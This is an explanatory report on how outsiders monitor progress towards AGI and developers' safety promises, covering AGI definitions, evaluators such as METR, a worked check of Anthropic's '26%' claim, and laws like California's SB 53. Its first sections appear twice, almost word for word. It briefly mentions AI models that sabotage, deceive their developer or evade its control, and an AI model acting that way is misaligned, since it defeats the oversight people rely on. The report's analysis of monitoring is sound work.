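# Independent monitoring of AGI and superintelligence development: who tracks it and how reliable they are

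## Who watches AI developers from outside, and what they can see

Independent monitors of AI development are people and organisations that follow AI companies without belonging to them or to a government. They follow the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The monitors include reporters, bloggers, forecasting groups, campaigners, academics who write tests for models, and a few small nonprofits that developers allow to examine a model before its release. Between them, they try to determine how far the developers have come towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and whether the developers keep their safety promises.

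### Why "how close are we?" is hard to report on

AGI usually means AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work, not just at one task such as chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

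AGI and superintelligence are both hard to measure. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), compared four definitions of AGI and found them incompatible. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by how far AI speeds up research. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, looks at how efficiently a system learns something new. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes another standard, that of a well-educated adult, and uses test batteries that psychologists give to people. On its scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Those models are old now, but the zeros show that a system can be very strong in some respects and still fail a definition that requires breadth.

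*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses the main families of AGI definition to assess the common claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those that rank systems by level of capability, those that use psychological test profiles, and Chollet's. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The individual verdicts deserve little weight because the paper is a single-author preprint, the author did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. But I don't expect newer models to remove the underlying disagreement, because the definitions measure different quantities.

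## Who watches AI developers from outside, and what they can see

Independent monitors of AI development are people and organisations that track AI companies but don't belong to them or to a government. They follow the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The monitors include reporters, bloggers, forecasting groups, campaigners, academics who write tests for models, and a few small nonprofits that developers allow to examine a model before its release. Between them, they try to establish how far the developers have progressed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and whether the developers keep their promises about safety.

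### Why "how close are we?" is hard to report on

In ordinary use, AGI means AI that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work, not just at one task such as chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

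AGI is hard to measure because developers and researchers define it differently. The Chinese technology site Huxiu compared four definitions in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) and found them incompatible. OpenAI's is based on economic value, Google DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on how much AI speeds up research. The fourth, from François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, is based on how efficiently a system learns something new. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes another standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult, and adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people. On its scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. Those models are old now, but the zeros show how a system can be strong in many areas and still fail a definition that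 requires breadth.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a common claim against the main families of AGI definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions that rank systems by capability level, those that use psychological test profiles, and Chollet's. Under the economic definitions, it couldn't be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The individual results deserve little weight today because this is a single-author preprint, the author did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. But newer models don't remove the underlying difficulty, which is that the definitions measure different quantities.

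When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Earlier that year, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, R&D World reported in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word no longer had any bearing on the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu. The agreement once had a clause triggered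 by AGI, which the two companies have since replaced with a fixed term.

Sceptics think announcements that AGI has arrived rely on changing what the term means. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, February 2026) argues, against an essay in *Nature*, that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) don't establish it. They may be right about the history, but no test result can settle which definition should be used. Aguilera Briones observes that whoever fixes the definition also fixes when a company can say it has reached AGI, which affects valuations and regulation. Meanwhile, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, increasingly prefers to talk about superintelligence instead.

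A model's score can vary even on an agreed test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, scored Astra at 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, the score was 99.9%. A monitor can report both scores accurately by stating which harness was used for each. The claim "seventy per cent of the way to AGI" has no such test conditions, so it is worth reporting mainly as an executive's statement.

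### Promises that outsiders could check

Whether companies keep their safety promises is easier to check, because since 2023 there have been written commitments to consult. In July of that year, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their systems tested by insiders and outsiders before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The wording was loose and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments, but outsiders could now compare what a company did with what it had promised.

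The commitments that sixteen companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 gave outsiders something firmer to check, because they included a deadline. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a written policy that lists dangerous capability levels and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Outsiders can see whether a framework exists by a given date, but it is much harder to see whether a company applied it to a model in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes compliance with voluntary commitments as "uneven".

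### Disclosure, monitoring, evaluation and audit

News reports tend to use these four words interchangeably. Suppose a developer claims that its new model refuses to help anyone build a biological weapon.

- **Official disclosure** is the developer publishing that claim, or filing it with a government, whether by choice or because a law demands it. The usual place is the system card, the report that comes out with a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Until someone outside checks the claim it remains a self-report, however precise the figure.
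- **Monitoring** is following such claims over time and reporting on them. A monitor might notice that the last system card gave a refusal rate and the new one leaves it out. This takes patience and an archive, and no permission from anybody.
- **Evaluation** is measurement. An evaluator sends the model a large number of dangerous requests and counts the refusals.
- **Audit** is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of whether a claim is true or a company meets a standard. An auditor would want the developer's own test logs, interviews with the staff who ran the tests, and proof that the version they tested is the version customers got.

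The definition of audit is close to the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for audits to rest on deep access to non-public information. The paper says that, by that standard, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The closest work it found was at the lowest of its four levels of assurance, such as a review by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

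Readers who mistake an evaluation for an audit will conclude more than the evaluation supports. METR's assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 examined whether the model could speed up AI research. METR stated that its summary did not assess whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals and constraints, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It would therefore be wrong to say that METR found the model safe. Official language can also blur the distinction between evaluations and audits. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). On its face, a company could honour that pledge with either an audit or an evaluation, which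 would give the public very different information.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to infer much from evaluation results about settings other than the ones tested.

### What monitors can see

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessment relies on public information and on products that anyone can use. Many of them work for evaluators or for bodies that promote auditing, so they are in a position to know how much access outsiders get, but they also have some interest in describing it as limited. In places they rely on their own experience because nobody had published better evidence. Developers have since given more outsiders access, but the new arrangements involve only a handful of organisations, so the claim about most assessment very likely still holds.

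Some outsiders can see **only public documents**, such as system cards, safety frameworks, research papers and the filings that some laws now require. Projects that grade developers, such as AI Lab Watch and the ratings by the French nonprofit SaferAI, work mainly from this material. Readers can use it to catch missing reports, late reports and reworded promises, but details left out of a report are harder to notice. According to Brundage and colleagues, some system cards mention outside testers without naming them, and Google DeepMind usually doesn't say who its testers are, so readers can't contact them.

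**The released product.** With a paid account, an outsider can send a model questions and study the answers. Evaluators call this black-box access, and most of them have no deeper access. It allows real experiments, but Brundage and colleagues list several problems, including providers updating a model halfway through an evaluation, switching to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy, and capping requests so low that a thorough test becomes impractical. A released model also has safeguards, so it may refuse to do something it is able to do. And a developer may use its most dangerous systems only in-house, where customers can't reach them.

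**Negotiated access.** Here a developer agrees to show an outsider something that the public cannot see. At the start of 2026 the whole inventory known to Brundage and colleagues was short:

- testing through the ordinary programming interface, sometimes before release;
- some internal documents, and private assurances from the company on particular points;
- the written-out reasoning that a model produces on the way to an answer;
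- versions of a model with fewer safeguards;
- one staff interview.

By November OpenAI had gone further and signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for work that can draw on source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but said the deal fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Because the developer can negotiate what an outsider sees and publishes, the terms of an agreement matter as much as the access.

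A regulator or a court can demand documents that a company would not volunteer. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers, Tom's Guide reported. Outside monitors have no such powers, but they can read internal documents once a lawsuit or an inquiry makes them public.

Journalists are hard to place in this scheme. Officially, they have the same access as any other reader, but an employee can show them more than a contracted evaluator gets to see. Such disclosures come without the developer's consent and usually without the surrounding context.

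### The main kinds of monitor

Funding varies a good deal within each row of the table, and the last column gives only the usual pattern.

| Kind | Examples | What they produce | What they can see | Who typically pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | The Atlantic, NPR | News, investigations, interviews | Public documents, products, and what insiders tell them | Subscribers, advertisers, donors |
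| Commentators | Zvi Mowshowitz, Gary Marcus | Newsletters, criticism, close readings of system cards | Public documents and products | Readers, sometimes grants |
| Forecasters | Metaculus, Forecasting Research Institute | Probabilities and dates for AI milestones | Mostly public information | Philanthropy, clients who commission forecasts |
| Think tanks | RAND, Centre for the Governance of AI | Policy reports, proposals for rules | Public documents, private conversations with officials and companies | Philanthropy, government contracts |
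| Campaign groups | PauseAI, ControlAI | Petitions, protests, briefings for legislators | Public documents | Individual donors, philanthropy |
| Commitment trackers | AI Lab Watch, SaferAI | Scorecards of company policies and conduct | Mainly public documents | Philanthropy, or the tracker's own spare time |
| Benchmark makers | ARC Prize Foundation, Epoch AI | Tests, scores, trend lines | Released products, sometimes a model before release | Philanthropy, sometimes developers |
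| Evaluators | METR, Apollo Research | Reports on dangerous abilities and behaviour | Released products and negotiated access | Philanthropy, sometimes developers |

Some organisations belong in more than one row. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence and also publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades the companies in that race. Its campaigning doesn't make the grades wrong, but readers should know about it.

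Evaluators see the most, but there are very few of them. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started METR alone, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop safety tests. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. They guessed that a few hundred people worldwide did this work full time, including those at government institutes. Demand jumped within a couple of months in the autumn of 2026, when developers began asking for evaluators on their premises. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for the work. The companies and evaluators had not yet agreed on an answer.

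## How to check a claim about AI progress

Most readers get figures about AI from an article about a company's announcement, or from a summary of that article. They have to judge the claim as well as its source, because a careful reporter can repeat a wrong number, and a company can publish a correct number even when it has a lot to gain from it.

### Judging the source

| Criterion | Question to ask | Sign of failure |
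|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the evidence | Did the source run the test, see the data or talk to someone who did? | The account leads back to no document, dataset or witness |
| Published method | Could a competent stranger work out what the source counted, and how? | A precise percentage with no account of what it is a percentage of |
| Independence | Who pays the source, gives it access, might hire it or is fighting it in court? | Readers learn of a tie from somebody else |
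| Relevant expertise | Has the source done this kind of work before? | Confident verdicts from someone who mixes up basic terms |
| Record | How did the source's earlier claims turn out? | The source mentions only its successes, or makes claims too vague to fail |
| Corrections | What does the source do after a mistake? | The text changes without a notice, or the error stays up |
| Gain | What does the source get if people believe it? | Every finding happens to favour its product or its cause |

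Independence depends on more than funding. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But it does accept access to models and free use of them from the developers it evaluates, and a developer that disliked one report could refuse to cooperate on the next. An evaluator may also hope for a job at a developer, while a former employee may have a grievance or still own shares. Someone who is suing a developer has a reason to make it look bad, but may also hold internal documents that a court forced the company to hand over.

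That last case shows why adding these criteria up into a single score is a mistake. A source that does well on one often does badly on another, and this is most true of the developers. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside companies like Anthropic. That is true, but relying on such evidence makes the public dependent on a company with products to sell. A university researcher has no such conflict of interest, but usually has access only to the released product.

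People close to the evidence can still misread it. In May 2026, METR reviewed the AI research and development section of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

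An outside review can be more independent than a company's own account but still leave readers unable to check its conclusion. METR, which had a good deal of independence from Anthropic, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Readers therefore couldn't check METR's conclusion for themselves.

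### Rating the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long rated the source of a report separately from the information in it. The Admiralty code, which NATO countries use in various versions, gives every report a letter and a number. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can yet judge. The number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that nobody can yet judge. An improbable report from a usually reliable source would get B5, and a stranger's report confirmed by independent witnesses would get F1.

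Rating the source separately from the claim is useful for AI news because it keeps readers from treating a source's good reputation as evidence for the claim. A respected newspaper might deserve a B, but an unverified company figure it publishes is still a self-report. The F rating for sources and the 6 rating for claims are also useful because they let a reader say "can't tell" without implying "probably false".

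The code helps less with the problems that cause most of the trouble in this field. It rates whether information is true, but the difficulty is often in working out what the information means. It also gives a source one letter for everything, although a developer may be reliable about how many AI agents it runs and much less reliable about whether it has crossed one of its own danger thresholds. People also find it hard to rate the source and the information separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace, who studied the scale for the US Army in 1968, found that most reports got matching ratings such as B2 or C3, which suggests that raters let one judgement determine the other.

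### The procedure

Checking a claim goes fastest in this order, because the early steps often make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Find the first statement. Follow the attributions back until they reach a document, a dataset or a witness. "According to reports" means that there is further to go. If the trail ends at an unnamed person, the claim needs the separate treatment that anonymous sources get.
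2. Read the definition behind the number, including what the percentage is a percentage of.
3. Ask who measured. The person who took the measurement may be neither the one who designed the scale nor the one who published the result.
4. Look for a measurement by someone with other interests. Nobody is free of interests, but two parties who would like different answers are unlikely to make the same convenient mistake.
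5. Count independent origins. Twenty articles about one blog post have one origin.
6. State the claim at the strength that the evidence allows. "Anthropic reports", "METR estimates from Anthropic's data" and "two groups with separate data found" make very different promises to a reader.

People tend to skip the definition behind a figure, which often resolves an apparent contradiction. In mid-2026, news reports put the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude at both over 80% and over 90%. The Decoder explained that the lower figure covered production code and the higher one included scripts and experiments.

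Claims about how much AI speeds up AI research vary widely. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR itself estimated from benchmark scores that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.15 times as fast. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from measuring different things. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait days for a training run. Infobae reported that METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster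 by the same factor.

### One origin, many articles

In circular citation, one writer makes a claim without evidence, another repeats it and cites the first, and the first then cites the second as confirmation. Complete circles are probably rare in AI news, but it is very common for dozens of outlets to repeat one statement and for readers to mistake the repetition for agreement.

Steven Greenberg measured something similar in medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), he mapped the citations among 242 papers on one belief about a muscle disease. The papers mostly cited those that supported the belief and largely ignored those that weakened it, and some cited a hypothesis as though it were a finding. The belief came to look better established than the evidence justified. News moves faster than medical research and has looser rules about citation, so its citations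 are probably no more reliable.

Machine-written summaries add more copies of a claim, and these may be published without anyone having read them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers by AI assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, such as missing attributions or wrong ones, which are worse for anyone trying to find where a claim was first made.

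In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared thousands of machine summaries with the original scientific texts and, for some of the texts, with summaries by people. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries as in the human ones. For example, a summary might turn a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general.

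Both studies tested models that are now out of date, and newer ones may well do better. Neither study covered news about AI progress. Whatever the exact error rates, a summary is useful for finding a source but is a poor substitute for reading it.

People also lose qualifiers. A summary line above KSL's article said that Anthropic was "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". The article reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly. The summary line turned a claim about the speed of development into one about how fast that speed is changing.

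### A worked example: Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026, Scripps News reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from effectively zero in February. This sounds as if an AI system runs about a quarter of the company's research.

**The first statement** of this claim is easy to find. Scripps attributed the figure to Anthropic, which had published it in a blog post on 17 September, together with other measures that it planned to update regularly. Some retellings were harder to trace. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* credited the Washington Post, which it said had reported on "an internal review". The blog post was public, but a reader of that article could easily think the newspaper had obtained a confidential document.

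**The definition** is narrower than the headline. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explained that the figure came from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates AI research and development work on a scale from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "Leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human in the loop, and Anthropic reported no work at that level in any area it measured.

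Several outlets left out parts of this definition. Scripps described Claude as taking a task through to a finished result, which is more than "most of a task". ABC Color headlined its story *Claude ya hace por sí solo una cuarta parte del trabajo* (2026), or "Claude already does a quarter of the work by itself", then explained in the article that people supervised it. The post also reported that AI either collaborates on or leads 90% or more of the work. In the Bloomberg story *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Shirin Ghaffary wrote that Claude leads 26% and "also collaborates" on about 90%, which adds up to 116% because the 26% is counted twice.

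Anthropic **did the measuring** itself, although a hurried reader could think that Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit, did. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* correctly credited Epoch with designing the scale, but Anthropic applied it to its own records, including workplace Slack messages. Anthropic also disclosed in its post that its own models made the ratings.

The figure could still be accurate. People couldn't easily read and rate so many records, and a model can apply a rule more consistently than a tired employee. But Claude was in effect grading Claude's contribution, from records that Anthropic holds, and a generous grader would inflate the result. Changes in how staff write up their work could also explain part of the rise since February. An outsider could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's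 ratings.

**Other measurements** have to come from other sources, and none of those available repeats the 26% measurement. They address the related question of whether AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. The share of work that AI leads isn't enough to determine this. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time, Claude did its part instantly, and everything else went at the old pace. The company would then work 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. In reality, Claude's part takes time, and Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

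Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out a few days after the post, found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. It did find a smaller acceleration, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as at least 1.5 times. The card and the 26% both come from Anthropic, so neither confirms the other, but the company's interests in the two were different. A large share of AI-led work makes Anthropic look advanced when it is about to sell shares, and supports its chief executive's call to slow the industry down. Anthropic has a reason to prefer a low estimate of acceleration, because it plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

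Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, read the same disclosure as evidence against an imminent intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he was impressed that AI collaborates on or leads over 90% of the work, but stressed that no cases were fully autonomous. He compared this with OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks, which show that its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. He estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

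Naam works for neither company, explains his reasoning and says he could be wrong. But his figures on work inside the companies come from the companies themselves, so he offers an interpretation and no new measurements. His estimate of the loop also depends on a model with many assumptions. His most solid point is also the simplest, that the work is still supervised.

Evidence now weighs against Naam's wider claim that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up, which Noahpinion, the blog that published him, recalled in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, though it credited a new type of model, the reasoning model, rather than AI doing research. On 5 November, METR published findings from inside Anthropic that included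 a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores dating from October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Its researchers had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

METR's finding may still be consistent with the system card, depending on how the speed-up is defined. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone took Anthropic from 1 to roughly 1.7, which is short of double. The inputs are uncertain, though, and METR's range for the true overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, means AI's contribution alone could be below or above double. METR also had scores from unreleased models, and it judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, KSL reported. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks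 Anthropic has probably crossed its line already. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also conceded "We redacted a lot" and promised a company analysis.

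**Counting origins** is now quick. The Reuters story appeared in Singapore's Business Times, on the website of the radio station 93.3 The Drive and on the Utah news site KSL. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) was another agency story about the same announcement. Including Scripps, Mint, Bloomberg, ABC Color and Yeni Şafak, the 26% has one origin across nine publications.

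When two outlets make the same mistake, they may have relied on the same source, even if neither credits the other. Mint and Reuters reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research done by AI, the share was about 12%. Bloomberg and Scripps both wrote that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". They mistook safety work for monitoring, which is only one kind of it, and research computing for the company's total, which also includes serving millions of customers. The two newsrooms could have made these mistakes separately, but a common source is more likely, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

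The evidence supports only a qualified version of the claim. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude could do most of the task from a general instruction, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, and no outsider has published a check of them. METR's evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, but it doesn't show that 26% is the right figure. Neither source supports the claim that Claude does a quarter of the research by itself.

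## What developers disclose, and to whom

Anthropic chose to publish its 26% figure, picked the scale behind it and is free to stop publishing it. Much of what other developers release is also voluntary. But some developer documents now have a regular form, and since 1 January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to produce several of them. The document a claim comes from determines who else has seen the claim and what can happen to the company if the claim is false.

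### The main official documents

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, Centre for the Governance of AI), a commentary, reports that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and that eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026. Developers write these policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them since February, so any claim about what it promises needs to specify the version. An outside party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, a much narrower question than whether the policy keeps anyone safe.

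Developers also write their own system cards and decide what goes into them, though outside testers sometimes contribute results. A card describes one model around the time of its release, so it is a poor source on what the company does between releases.

Risk reports are meant to fill that gap. Anthropic introduced them in February 2026 and promised to publish one every three to six months. As Williams and Freund describe them, they cover all of the company's released models, give an overall judgement of the danger, and explain why the company went ahead anyway. They also cover models that only staff use, if Anthropic decides that these add significant risk. Under the February rules, outside review was compulsory only if a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security, and Anthropic also judged that it had redacted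 the report significantly. METR has nonetheless reviewed sections of these reports.

An incident report describes something that has gone wrong, such as a theft of model weights. The developer writes it for a government, and the public usually sees a version only if the company publishes one. A transparency filing is a disclosure that a law requires at fixed intervals or when a company releases a model. California's rules on these filings are the most useful to know in detail because most leading American developers have to follow them.

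### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, provides an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training on top of the first run. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

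The act deals only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
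- evading the control of its developer or user.

A company can therefore fully comply without publishing anything about job losses or misinformation. It doesn't have to report its progress towards AGI either, except where that is relevant to one of these dangers.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. They must follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The content is mostly up to them. They must describe their thresholds and their approach to using outside assessors, but the act doesn't set the thresholds or require them to hire assessors.

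Developers must issue a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers' reports contain little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this counts as the transparency report, so there may be no separate document.

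Other documents go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's public records law exempts these reports, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The act covers so few companies that the office may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

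The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four types require actual harm: death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights, death or injury caused by a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer would fit none of these types, so a year with no reported incidents could still include events that most people would call serious. The public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the reports that developers send.

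A large developer that fails to publish or report what it should, makes a prohibited false statement, or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the money alone is unlikely to deter anyone, but a public lawsuit over a false safety claim might.

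Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Outside monitors can learn from these descriptions which subjects to ask about.

### The EU, New York and Illinois

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it send a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues,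 2026). Companies must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on their severity.

The public doesn't normally see the full European reports. However, Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's public risk reports is broadly consistent with what companies have to give the AI Office and what they send to California each quarter. Reading a risk report therefore gives some idea of what regulators receive, at least from Anthropic.

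New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles California's SB 53, and its wording on internal risks, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, is partly identical. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, helps explain the resemblance. It found that the most heavily regulatory state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Such laws mainly add legal consequences for companies that already published a lot, so more of the new information should come from companies that published little.

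Illinois goes further than California in checking developers, because its SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. The value of these audits will depend on how much non-public information the auditors can see.

The table below, based mainly on SB 53, shows who routinely receives what under these rules. A company can still volunteer the material in the last column, and a regulator or court may be able to demand it.

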